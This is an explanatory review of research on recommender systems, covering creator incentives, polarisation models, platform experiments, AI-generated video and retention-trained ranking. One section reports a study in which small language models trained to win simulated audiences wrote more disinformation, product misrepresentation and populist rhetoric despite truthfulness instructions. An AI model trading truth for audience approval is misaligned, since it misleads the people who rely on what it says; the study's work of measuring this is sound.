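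The proof has two main parts. First, from almost any arrangement, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to polarisation. Each step in that sequence has a positive probability, so the whole sequence will eventually happen by chance. Second, once everyone is near c or −c, no recommendation can move anyone out of their cluster, because each update pulls a user or creator towards a point within it.

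The theorem does not specify how long this takes. With 50 creators, 100 users and a softmax temperature of 1, the proof's lower bound on the probability of getting the right recommendations in a single round is about 10⁻²⁵⁷. The simulations are better evidence about speed. In a simulation with those settings, using lists of ten numbers and random starting points, the creators were almost perfectly polarised after 1,000 rounds.

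Common ways of adding variety don't prevent this outcome. If a platform sends a little random traffic to every creator, or gives a bonus to items unlike those the user has seen recently, every creator has some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies. In the simulations, more random recommendations generally polarised the system faster, because creators who share an audience move in similar directions.

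Strictly limiting which creators each user can see does reduce polarisation. Lin and colleagues measured polarisation by the average absolute value of the dot product between creators, where 1 means complete polarisation. It reached 1.00 when users could see any of the 50 creators. When the system chose only among each user's 20 best matches, it was 0.68. With ten matches it was 0.50, and with one it was 0.27, about the same as for creators scattered at random. But each user then sees only one kind of content, even though the platform as a whole stays varied.

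By contrast, in runs that hid only what users dislike, nearly all the creators ended up in the same place. Dislikes push people apart in this model, so a filter that removes them leaves mostly the forces that pull people together. A much stricter filter, which allowed only matches within 45 degrees, kept the creators spread out.

The theorem takes the recommendation rule as given. In a further simulation based on MovieLens, Lin and colleagues retrained a two-tower model as users and creators changed, and the results were similar. They also found less polarisation when they held fixed some of the numbers describing each user, to represent traits such as age. They suggest such traits may be one reason real platforms are less polarised than their theory predicts.

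### Good matches and busy creators

Exploration looks better when judged by how much creators post. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each creator has a fixed subject and quality and chooses only how many items to make. A creator's share of a user's attention is proportional to x · exp(w/τ), where x is the number of items, w is how well the creator suits the user, and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature means more exploration.

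Suppose 100 identical viewers choose between two creators, one whose work scores 0.9 for how well it matches their tastes and one whose work scores 0.4. Making a video costs as much as one viewer is worth. At equilibrium, both creators make the same number of videos.

| Temperature | Attention to the better match | Average match | Total videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.65 | 50 |
| 0.46 | 75% | 0.78 | 38 |
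| 0.23 | 90% | 0.85 | 18 |
| 0.11 | 99% | 0.90 | 2 |

As the matching improves, the preferred creator can win almost the whole audience with very few videos, while the other creator can't win much of it however many they make. As in the exposure games, a creator has most to gain when the contest is even.

Yao and colleagues prove that, for any number of creators and one type of user, better matching raises the average match but, past some point, lowers the total number of items. They found the same trade-off in simulations of 1,000 varied users and 200 creators, using both artificial and MovieLens data. They then tested a method that searches for the best amount of exploration for each user. It raised a combined score for matching and volume by over 20% compared with almost no exploration, and it gave more exploration to users who liked many creators about equally. Using the same amount of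 exploration for every user raised the score nearly as much.

The size of that gain depends on how much weight the researchers chose to give volume in the combined score. Users in their model don't benefit from a larger supply, so if every creator doubled their output, the average match would stay the same. The score uses volume as a proxy for the platform's future health, on the assumption that people tire of old videos. That is plausible for a feed of short videos, but the model holds quality fixed, and a creator who has to post twice as often may well make worse videos.

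In Hron and colleagues' exposure game, heavy exploration drove creators out of niches. In this model, creators can't leave their niches, so they respond to the weaker competition by posting more.

### The diversity paradox

Even without creators, a system that keeps retraining can change what people consume. Some studies have found a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but consumption across the whole population more concentrated. This can happen if the system introduces many people to the same new things.

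*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in simulations that started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users. The simulated users then made choices for two simulated years while the system retrained every month. At each choice, a user followed the recommendations with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which the researchers set at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. They repeated this with eight kinds of recommender system.

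They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when one item makes up nearly all of it. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more varied histories. On Amazon, the effect was weaker and depended on the system. Total consumption on Amazon generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With one system, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Earlier studies described roughly the same paradox.

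But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation over time, they found that individual variety fell throughout, at every adoption rate and with every system. Heavy users of recommendations started with more variety, but theirs fell too.

This narrowing also occurred when the adoption rate was zero, so recommendations can't explain all of it. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40% are popular with everyone. These lists update every month, so users would probably repeat themselves even without a recommender system. The simulation shows that a comparison at a single date can mislead, because a system can look good for variety next to the alternative while variety declines under both. The simulation's catalogue never changes, so it can't show whether new work from creators would slow the decline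 or speed it up.

### Feedback that amplifies and feedback that corrects

Engineers have long studied loops like these in machines. In positive feedback, a small change leads to more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a squeal. In negative feedback, a change triggers a correction, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. "Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good.

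De Pasquale and colleagues describe recommender systems in these terms. In one of their examples, a user's opinion is a number x between 0 and 1, and the system shows content with a stance r of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After each item, the opinion becomes

(1 − α)x + αr

where α is the strength of the influence. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items. Each item makes the system's next choice more certain and moves the user further in the same direction. If the system picks the stance at random one time in five, opinions fluctuate and stay away from the extremes, but engagement falls.

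Creators may also leave when too few people see their work. In another example, two groups, each with 100 users, prefer one creator, and a third group of ten prefers another. If the system shows everyone their favourite, the second creator gets about 5% of the exposure. If creators need 10% to stay, the second creator leaves, and the best remaining match for the ten users falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Giving every user their best match at first therefore leaves these ten worse off later.

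A guaranteed minimum exposure would keep that creator, but it would also force the system to promote a third creator whom hardly anyone likes. De Pasquale and colleagues get better results in this example by tying the guarantee to how many users would value a creator's work.

A platform can meet such a guarantee with negative feedback. Suppose a group of creators should get 1,000 showings over ten days and has had only 300 after five, when an even pace would have brought 500. The system multiplies the shortfall of 200 by a constant, say 0.001, and adds the resulting 0.2 to the ranking score of everything the group makes. The bonus shrinks as the group catches up and disappears once the group is back on schedule. This method is called proportional control, and it takes so little computation that it can run on every request. Choosing the target is harder, because it requires forecasting how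 users and creators will respond over months. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that few validated models exist for making such forecasts.

### What creators know, and why the models disagree

These results rest on different kinds of evidence and give creators very different amounts of information.

| Work | Proved | Shown only by simulation | What creators know or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Effort fades under Hedge and EXP3, and a threshold can sustain it | Nothing | Know the learning rule and plan every item in advance |
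| Lin and colleagues | Polarisation, if every creator can reach every user | Its speed, and the benefit of strict filtering | See how their own viewers responded |
| Yao and colleagues | The trade-off for one type of user | The trade-off for varied users | Find their best output, if necessary by trial and error |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Nothing | All results | No creators |
| De Pasquale and colleagues | Drift to extremes under the simple opinion rule | Effects of varied content and exposure guarantees | Leave if they get too little exposure |

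Hu and colleagues make the most demanding assumption, that creators know how fast the system learns. Few YouTubers do, and one who wrongly believed that a single good video would transform their channel might work much harder than the theorem allows. Hu and colleagues' creators also can't change plans after a lucky break. Lin and colleagues' creators need much less information but never think ahead. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its creators get feedback only from users who consume their work, though these creators also tend to stick to their earlier positions.

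Content converges in some models and splits apart in others, partly because the models differ on whether creators avoid their rivals. In Acharya and colleagues' game, creators gain less from a crowded subject, so some move to another. In Lin and colleagues' model, creators follow their viewers however many others do the same, so nothing drives them out of a crowded cluster. The result also depends on whether users' tastes change. If tastes stay fixed, a varied audience gives creators a lasting reason to make varied content, but in Lin and colleagues' model the audience bunches together along with the creators.

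The models differ most in how users react to content they dislike. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, users move a little towards everything they see, so random recommendations pull them back from the extremes. Lin and colleagues assume that users move away from what they dislike, so the same recommendations can drive them to opposite extremes. A platform that wanted to reduce polarisation would first need to find out how its own users react, because the two models imply opposite policies. Some users may do neither. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, which their simple model leaves out.

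## What have studies on real platforms found about how creators respond?

The models of creators predict both how much people will make and what they will make. Platforms have tested the predictions about quantity in experiments on millions of accounts, and creators who got more exposure or more likes posted slightly more. Evidence about what creators make is much weaker and comes mostly from viewing figures, correlations and the testimony of people who write posts for a living, because experimenters have rarely examined the content itself.

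### How much creators make

In March 2022, a large Asian short-video platform took 960,401 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers and ranked the videos of a random half of them higher for two weeks. Hu, Huang and Zhang report in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that the boosted creators got 266% more exposure than the others and uploaded 5.87% more videos. They also uploaded on 2.9% more days, replied more often to comments on their own videos and gained almost four times as many new followers.

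This response is small, given that exposure rose to about 3.7 times its usual level. If each doubling of exposure has the same effect, a doubling brings about 3% more videos. The response may be small partly because most of these accounts are barely active, with only one in five uploading anything during the two weeks. Chance may also account for a little of the difference, since the boosted half had uploaded about 1% more than the other half before the experiment began.

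Hu, Huang and Zhang report a stronger effect among the more popular small creators and advise platforms to favour them. The increase in the number of videos was about seven times as large for this group as for the rest. But these creators already uploaded about 13 times as many videos, so their output rose by only about 3%, compared with 6% for everyone else. They also attracted 79% of the views in the sample, so the platform probably used far more traffic to get each extra video from them.

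Twitter ran a larger test with 4.87 million users in September 2021, which Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) describe in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* For about two weeks, Twitter boosted a third of the users by multiplying their tweets' ranking scores by 16, which might lift a tweet from 300th place in someone's feed to 100th. The users didn't know about the boost, and Twitter did not yet display view counts, so they could notice only the extra likes, replies and retweets. In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users wrote 1.7% more tweets than the other users, liked 1.7% more of other people's tweets and spent 1% more time on Twitter.

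A few accounts received most of the extra attention. Boosted users received 724 likes, replies and retweets on average, compared with 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups. This makes the effect of a single like hard to estimate. Dividing the average number of extra tweets by the average number of extra responses gives one more tweet for nearly 700 responses. A method that lets the effect differ between users gives one more tweet for every 24 responses. The first figure mainly reflects users who gained thousands of likes and may hardly have noticed one more. The second averages a separate machine-learning estimate for each user, and over a quarter of those estimates are negative. The negative estimates are more likely to be noise than a sign that getting a like made people tweet less.

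Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such estimates in the ranking itself. If s is the usual score, the new score would be

s × (1 + λθ)

where θ is the extra activity that one more response should draw from the author, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose two tweets both have a 5% chance of a like and λ is 0.5. One author would spend two more minutes on Twitter after a like, and the other wouldn't react. The first tweet then scores 0.10 and the second 0.05, so a reader sees the first one because of what a like would do to its author.

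By these estimates, giving one extra response to each of the most responsive 1% of users would add 2.4 minutes per person, about four times as much as giving one to each of the most active 1%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the highest of millions of noisy estimates tend to be too high by chance.

Neither experiment can show whether a platform would get more content overall by changing its ranking. Each boosted a tiny part of the platform, 0.8% of active users in Twitter's case, and the extra exposure was taken from everyone else. If Twitter had multiplied every score by 16, every feed would have stayed in the same order. The experiments measure how individual creators respond to extra exposure, which is useful for checking a model's assumptions about individuals but little help in predicting a new equilibrium across the platform.

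Hu, Huang and Zhang cite a study by Foerderer and colleagues in which the remaining creators cut their contributions by 17 to 20% after a star creator left. If creators were competing for a fixed amount of exposure, as in the exposure games, the departure should have left more for the others. Perhaps the star's viewers left too, or the remaining creators felt less pressure to keep up.

The short-video platform also tested how much small creators' videos matter to viewers. In December 2022, it removed half of these videos from those it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers and left the feeds of 9.1 million others unchanged. Over 11 days, the first group watched 0.33% more than the second. The gain came from less active viewers. The most active viewers, who are 1.8% of the total but account for 42% of watch time, watched about 0.1% less. Hu, Huang and Zhang infer that active viewers value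 the variety that small creators bring, and they recommend showing small creators' videos mainly to them.

Both findings are shaky. In the week before the experiment, the group that was about to lose videos already watched 0.25% more than the other group, a difference three-quarters as large as the later one. The gap between active and less active viewers is statistically significant, but given the published standard errors, the fall among active viewers could easily be due to chance.

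The experiment shows that a platform can remove half the videos by about 99% of its creators with little effect on viewing over 11 days. Acting on this result might still hurt the platform later, because some of its small creators will be popular next year.

### What creators make

The theory's predictions about content concern rules that favour one kind of content over another, such as a ranking score that rewards replies. The two boosting experiments could not have tested these predictions, even if someone had analysed the videos and tweets, because a boost to everything a person posts makes each additional post more valuable, whatever its subject.

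Hu, Huang and Zhang looked for changes in quality. Likes and comments per view stayed about the same, and shares per view rose slightly, so they conclude that creators made more videos without making worse ones. But the boost changed who saw the videos. Viewers further from a creator's usual audience would normally like the videos less, so quality might have improved even where the rates stayed the same. The rates also exclude the shortest views, where dislike would be most obvious.

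An experiment on Instagram Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, came closer to the theory. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) worry that creators all make content for the largest audience because they can't see which other viewers are badly served. To address this, they show new videos more widely to groups of users who are less satisfied than before. If a video about beekeeping then gets likes from an overlooked group, its creator has a reason to make another.

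The researchers sorted users into hundreds of groups by country, gender and activity. Each day, they compared each group's likes per showing with its average over the previous two days and gave more weight to groups where the rate had fallen. Instagram normally shows a user only the new videos in the top 1% by predicted relevance. For groups given more weight, the system relaxed this limit in steps, to the top 5%, the top 10% and eventually the top 90%.

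In an ordinary A/B test of creators, their work normally reaches users in both versions, so one version can influence the other. To prevent this, Yao's team paired 3% of creators with 3% of users in each version and showed each set of users only videos by their own set of creators. Each version worked like a small separate platform, where creators and viewers could respond to each other without influencing the other version.

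After three weeks, likes per showing were 1.13% higher under the new rule. Users saw 0.76% more new videos and watched videos on 0.71% more topics. Yao and colleagues take the higher numbers of likes and new videos together as a sign that many creators had begun making more targeted content for niche groups.

The viewing figures can be explained without any change in what creators made. A rule that lets more new videos through will show people more new videos and more topics on the first day, using videos that already exist. Likes could also rise without creators changing their videos, if the usual limit was too strict for some groups. Knowing whether likes rose at once or gradually would help show whether creators responded, but Yao and colleagues give a weekly series only for the number of creators active each day. Among creators with over 1,000 followers, that number was 0.2% lower than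 under the old rule in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second and 0.48% higher in the third. They suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

They also report a correlation of 0.2, across hundreds of topics, between how often a topic is shown and how many new videos are made about it. This fits with creators choosing topics that get more exposure, but it would also appear if topics were shown more because more videos were made about them.

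Some experiments have tested how visible recognition affects what creators make next, with conflicting results. According to Mummalaneni and colleagues, Burtch and colleagues found in 2022 that Reddit users who received an award went on to write posts similar to the ones that had won it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that recognition on an image-sharing platform led people away from what they had done before. An award differs from a ranking score because it arrives once, with a message attached. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people always repeat whatever gets rewarded, as creators do in many of the models.

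The best-known claim about content concerns Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, which gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on leaked internal documents, that political parties in Europe had told Facebook the change pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed the shift to the algorithm.

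Testimony like this is valuable because the people who wrote the posts know what they were trying to achieve, which viewing figures can't show. They described a deliberate response to the ranking, as the former Fox News producer did. The claim was also embarrassing to the party, which makes it more believable.

But the 80% is an estimate by the people involved, who might prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Poland also held European and national parliamentary elections in 2019, and campaigns tend to turn negative as elections approach. The report is evidence that at least one party believed it was responding to the formula, but it doesn't establish how much of the change the formula caused or whether parties that didn't complain had changed too. Researchers could check the formula's effect by classifying the party's posts from before and after 2018 and comparing them with its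 posts on a network that kept its ranking the same.

For *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues trained a program to detect moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. In experiments with 240 people on a simulated social network, positive feedback for outraged posts also made participants more likely to choose such posts.

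This supports a different mechanism from the one the Polish party described. People can pick up a habit from likes alone, without studying the formula or planning a strategy. The Twitter data can't fully establish the cause, because a shocking event can make people angrier and also make their friends more likely to applaud anger. The simulated network avoids that problem, but its participants had no followers or reputation to protect. Neither part of the study changed a ranking rule, so it didn't test whether ranking affects how many likes outrage gets.

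### When content becomes cheap

Generative AI changes the feedback loop because each attempt takes less work. A creator who needed a day to make a video can now make several in an hour. In models where a creator's share of attention grows with the number of items they produce, this directly increases their exposure.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform added its own AI video tool to one channel, Local Life, in early 2024. Over the following year, about 35% of the channel's active creators adopted the tool, and AI-made videos reached about 30% of uploads.

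The researchers formed 2,497 pairs, matching creators who first used the AI tool in late March 2025 with creators who never used it but worked in the same city and category and had a similar record of uploads, views and followers. In April and May, the AI user in a pair typically uploaded four more videos than the non-user. Total views were about the same.

The AI users needed more videos because viewers liked each one less. Shi and colleagues compared 47,288 pairs of viewings, matched on the viewer, the creator and the time of day. Viewers were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI-made video for seven seconds (or to the end, if it was shorter) and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. The AI videos were about half as long on average, which should have made them easier to finish, so the gap in completion rates may understate how much people preferred human-made videos.

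The arrangement can suit creators even though it doesn't suit viewers. If one creator films five videos that get 1,000 views each and another generates ten that get 500 each, both get 5,000 views, but the second has probably done much less work. Viewers have to scroll past twice as many videos for the same total.

The recommender system limited the reach of AI-made videos. Over a month, the typical AI-made video got 59 fewer showings than a matched human-made one, and it stopped being shown sooner. When uploads of AI videos rose, the exposure of each new AI video fell over the next few days, while human-made videos showed no such pattern. Viewers' average tendency to keep watching stayed about the same as AI uploads grew.

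This is negative feedback, and it can happen without a rule against AI, because the system already gives lower scores to videos that people tend to skip. Some of the fall may have happened just because more videos were competing for the same viewers, which means fewer showings for each. A version of the system that relied on how the whole population responded to a video showed fewer AI videos than one that relied on each individual's own responses.

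The matching leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Over the previous 60 days, the matched groups had uploaded almost the same number of videos, but in the last 14 days, the future AI users had uploaded 20% more. They may have been speeding up already and adopted the tool for that reason. The platform's AI labels may also have missed some AI-made videos. When Shi and colleagues ran an outside detector on a sample of videos without the label, it flagged 24% as AI-made. If many of those flags were correct, the study compared videos from the platform's own tool with a mixture of human and AI work. The data also come from one channel on one platform, and several authors work at the video company Kuaishou.

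A second concern is that cheap content changes the mix of what is available. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator can either make one item by hand, at a cost, in the style they like, or take a free one from an AI generator. The generator produces some styles more often than others, in proportions that don't match viewers' tastes. Viewers like generated items as much as handmade ones of the same style, and items in undersupplied styles earn more.

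For example, suppose half the viewers want pictures of greyhounds and half want terriers, and creators' own preferences are split the same way. The generator draws terriers 80% of the time. Each picture earns the square root of its breed's share of viewers divided by its breed's share of pictures, and making one by hand costs 0.5. If everyone works by hand, the mix matches demand, so every picture earns 1 and its creator keeps 0.5. Anyone who switches to the generator keeps 1, so people switch and the share of terriers grows.

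The switching stops when 76% of the pictures show terriers and 24% show greyhounds. A greyhound picture then earns 1.44, so a greyhound lover who works by hand keeps 0.94, which is also what a generated picture earns on average. By then, about 95% of the pictures come from the generator, and total engagement is about 4% below its maximum.

In this model, the generator always distorts the mix of content without extra payments. If the mix matched demand, every item would earn the same, so everyone would prefer to use the generator, which is free, and the mix would become whatever the generator produces.

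Payments can reduce the use of AI but can't end it, because the platform can't tell how an item was made. Any bonus for handmade items in a style also goes to generated items in that style. To keep every creator working by hand, the bonus for each style would have to exceed the average bonus on generated items by at least the cost of handwork. That is impossible because the bonuses can't all exceed their average.

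Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for any item whose earnings pass a threshold. In the example, the bonus would reward greyhound pictures, whether people or AI made them, and lead more greyhound lovers to return to making pictures by hand. The platform would not need an AI detector, because high earnings already indicate that a style is scarce.

The result depends on creators being unable to steer the generator easily. The greyhound example is unrealistic if taken literally, because anyone can now ask for a greyhound and get one. Chaimanowong intends the model to cover differences that remain after a request, such as mood or composition, and treats further steering as extra work. The distortion should therefore be strongest in qualities that people find hard to describe. The model also leaves out the main finding from the Chinese platform, that viewers liked the AI videos less.

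### Language models trained to win an audience

When the creator is a language model, researchers can watch its content change as it learns from an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

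For each product, candidate or article, a language model wrote two versions. A second model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained model on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to check its texts for problems such as false claims. The table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after training by the second method.

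| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

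Across both training methods, results got worse in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time.

Llama also became more popular on the same task, winning 52.4% of comparisons, while its rate of disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Training to win an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. The two models' disinformation rates started far apart and ended fairly close, at 4.8% and 5.5%. Both models may have moved towards what this audience rewards, though two models are too few to tell.

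How much truthfulness changed was also only weakly related to how much a model gained. Qwen's sales pitches beat an even split by only 0.5 percentage points, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. The increase looks more like a side effect of training than a tactic the model learned because it raised sales.

The simulated audience saw only the two texts and had no product to try or article to check. It also never encountered the same writer again, so a false claim could not damage a writer's reputation. El and Zou also tested one set of sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the persuasive gains carried over to humans, but it doesn't show whether the false claims contributed to them.

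The experiment only loosely resembles how human creators work. It is much closer to how a company might tune an automated account, which could generate many posts, keep the ones that do well and train on them every night. Such an account would adapt to feedback as quickly as it was retrained.

### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment on how ranking affects what creators post would have to change what the ranking rewards. For instance, a platform could double the weight on replies in some places but not others. The theory predicts more posts that provoke replies, including hostile ones, where the weight was doubled.

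Creators would need an audience that follows the same rule, as in the Instagram test, and months instead of weeks, because they learn mostly from how their earlier posts performed. The platform could tell a random half of the creators about the new weight. If only the informed half changed what they made, the cause would be strategy. If both halves changed equally, it would be habit or trial and error.

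Researchers should then examine everything creators upload, including posts that hardly anyone sees. If they sampled only what users see, they couldn't tell whether creators were making more divisive posts or the platform was showing more of the existing ones, which happens as soon as replies get more weight. People who don't know which rule applied should classify at least part of the sample, to check the software that classifies the rest. Following the same creators from before the change would separate those who altered their work from those who joined or left.

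Creators copy each other, so their posts are not independent observations. If they were, about 15,000 posts under each rule would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of hostile posts from 10% to 11%. But one successful format can spread through a whole group in a week, so two large groups could differ because of a single fashion. The platform would do better to randomise dozens of communities that rarely see each other's posts, such as users of different languages, and count each community as one observation.

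Finally, the platform should restore the old weight and keep measuring. If hostile posts became rarer again, that would be strong evidence that the weight had caused the increase. If they didn't, creators might have formed a habit of writing them or gained an audience that expected them, and restoring the weight would not be enough to undo the effect.

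## Are recommender systems trained to bring users back?

A few large companies train their recommender systems to bring users back. The ranking scores described so far add up predictions about a single item, such as the chance of a like or a reply. Whether someone opens the app again tomorrow depends on everything they watched that evening, and on much that has nothing to do with the app. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has trained a policy directly on the time between a user's visits. Pinterest and Netflix train on things people do during a visit that tend to come before a return.

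### Learning from the gap between visits

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's method, RLUR. Other models predict how a user will respond to each video, and RLUR chooses the weights on those predictions. Engineers at X and Facebook set these weights by hand.

A session runs from when a user opens the app until they leave. During a session, the app repeatedly requests more videos, and the system returns six each time. At each request, RLUR receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on their past behaviour, their responses to the last three batches of videos, and the new candidates. RLUR's action is a list of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, on predicted watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, shares, comments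 and visits to the creator's page.

The training aims to make this sum as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the second, T₂ is the next such gap, and so on. The discount factor γ, which Kuaishou set at 0.95, makes later gaps count slightly less.

Suppose one set of weights brings a user back after 6 hours but bores them on the second visit, so the next gap is 30 hours. Another set leads to two gaps of 10 hours. The first scores 6 + 0.95 × 30 = 34.5 and the second 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, so RLUR would select the second, while a system that minimized only the next gap would select the first.

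A session with five requests involves five sets of weights and 30 videos but ends in a single gap, and the log doesn't show which videos affected it. RLUR therefore trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the discounted sum of future gaps from the state and the weights. At each request except the last, training moves the critic's estimate towards its estimate at the next request. At the last request, the target is the actual gap plus 0.95 times the estimate for the next session. Over many sessions, this raises the estimates for earlier requests that tend to lead to long gaps. The policy learns to choose weights for which the critic's estimate is low.

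Return times are also noisy. Public events keep people away, weekends differ from weekdays, and heavy users come back quickly whatever they have just seen. RLUR corrects for some of this by dividing each return time by a predicted return time. Cai and colleagues choose a time L so that 60% of all return times are shorter than L, then train a model to estimate the probability p that a particular user will return sooner than L. The predicted return time is (1 − p)L.

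If L is 20 hours, the predicted gap is 5 hours for a heavy user with a p of 0.75 and 15 hours for an occasional user with a p of 0.25. If both return after 10 hours, the heavy user's gap counts as 2 and the occasional user's as 0.67, so the same absence is a bad result for the heavy user and a good one for the occasional user. RLUR caps this value at 3. It also uses separate policies for heavy and light users, so that heavy users don't dominate the training.

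Delay also makes training unstable. In a game, a reward can arrive immediately, but a user may take days to return, and the policy may have changed by then. When it has, the data record choices the current policy would rarely make, and RLUR gives such data less weight.

Besides users' returns, RLUR rewards the policy for watch time and interactions during the session, because these session signals arrive quickly and users who respond more tend to return sooner.

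### Why a fraction of a percent counts

Kuaishou tested RLUR on live users against its older method, which searches for good weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, users served by RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Kuaishou then adopted RLUR fully, so it is an exception to De Pasquale and colleagues' description of reinforcement learning as largely experimental.

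These effects are tiny for an individual user. If 80% of users normally come back the next day, a rise of 0.053% means about four more returning users per 10,000. But Kuaishou now has over 400 million daily users, and 0.2% of that is 800,000 people. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation*, a paper from April 2026, equates a 0.162% gain in a seven-day retention measure with roughly one million more users a day.

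Cai and colleagues write that a 0.01% improvement in retention is already statistically significant on short-video platforms, which is partly why they regard their gains as large. That threshold seems optimistic for an ordinary test. *SWIM* (2026) reports a one-week experiment on 5% of the traffic in Kuaishou's main feed, or around 20 million users a day. Seven-day retention rose by 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. A test of that size could not reliably detect an effect of 0.01%. RLUR's gains are several times larger, and its test ran for much longer.

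The live test can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding returns, because RLUR also learns differently from the older method and adjusts the weights at every request. A simulation built from Kuaishou's public data isolates one part of the objective. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.001 days with a simple version of RLUR that considered only the next gap between visits, 1.961 days with a version that also counted later gaps, and 1.892 days with the full method.

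### Pinterest's stand-ins for retention

Pinterest, where users save images to their own collections, has avoided rewards that arrive days late. Its researchers have instead looked for behaviour that occurs soon after a recommendation and predicts that the user will return.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) focuses on users saving a Pin and later going back to it. Users who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days over the next month. Opening the Pin again predicted this activity better than scrolling past it. Most returns happened soon after saving, with users reopening 4.7% of saved Pins on the day they saved them but only 0.3% on the ninth day after.

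The researchers therefore counted a Pin as revisited if the user opened it within a week or scrolled past it on the same day. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and revisit it, and added this prediction to the ranking score, weighting it 1.27 times as heavily as a save.

Early revisits are correlated with later activity but may not cause it. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, active users may simply come back sooner. Their live test, which ran for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, is better evidence. The new version raised the number of active users by 0.1% and total time spent by 0.39%. But it also gave the model records of how often people had revisited each Pin, so some of the gain may have come from those records rather than the new target.

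The change increased saves most for subjects with a high predicted chance of being saved and revisited, such as beauty and architecture, while finance, health and quotes tended to lose saves. Rewarding retention can therefore give creators a reason to change subject, just as rewarding replies can.

A second Pinterest team, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), searched for stand-ins more systematically in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They began with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team tested around 1,000 measures of what people did on the day between the two periods to see which predicted this increase.

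People who see more Pins do more of everything, so the researchers divided each count by the number of Pins the person saw and subtracted that person's usual rate. For example, someone who normally saves 2 of every 100 Pins, but today saves 10 of 200, scores 5 − 2 = 3 extra saves per 100. After this adjustment, several signs of light browsing, such as brief contact with many subjects, went from predicting more activity to predicting less. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins still predicted more activity.

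Even together, the measures predicted the change only moderately well. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model would rank the person who became active higher 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that saving Pins may lead people to browse longer and return sooner. People who had just enlarged and saved a Pin in the main feed averaged 7.8 further feed views in that session, compared with 4.45 for people who had only reached the feed. The median time to the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after briefer ones. They call this evidence "observational rather than causal". A person planning a wedding, for example, will probably save more, browse longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends.

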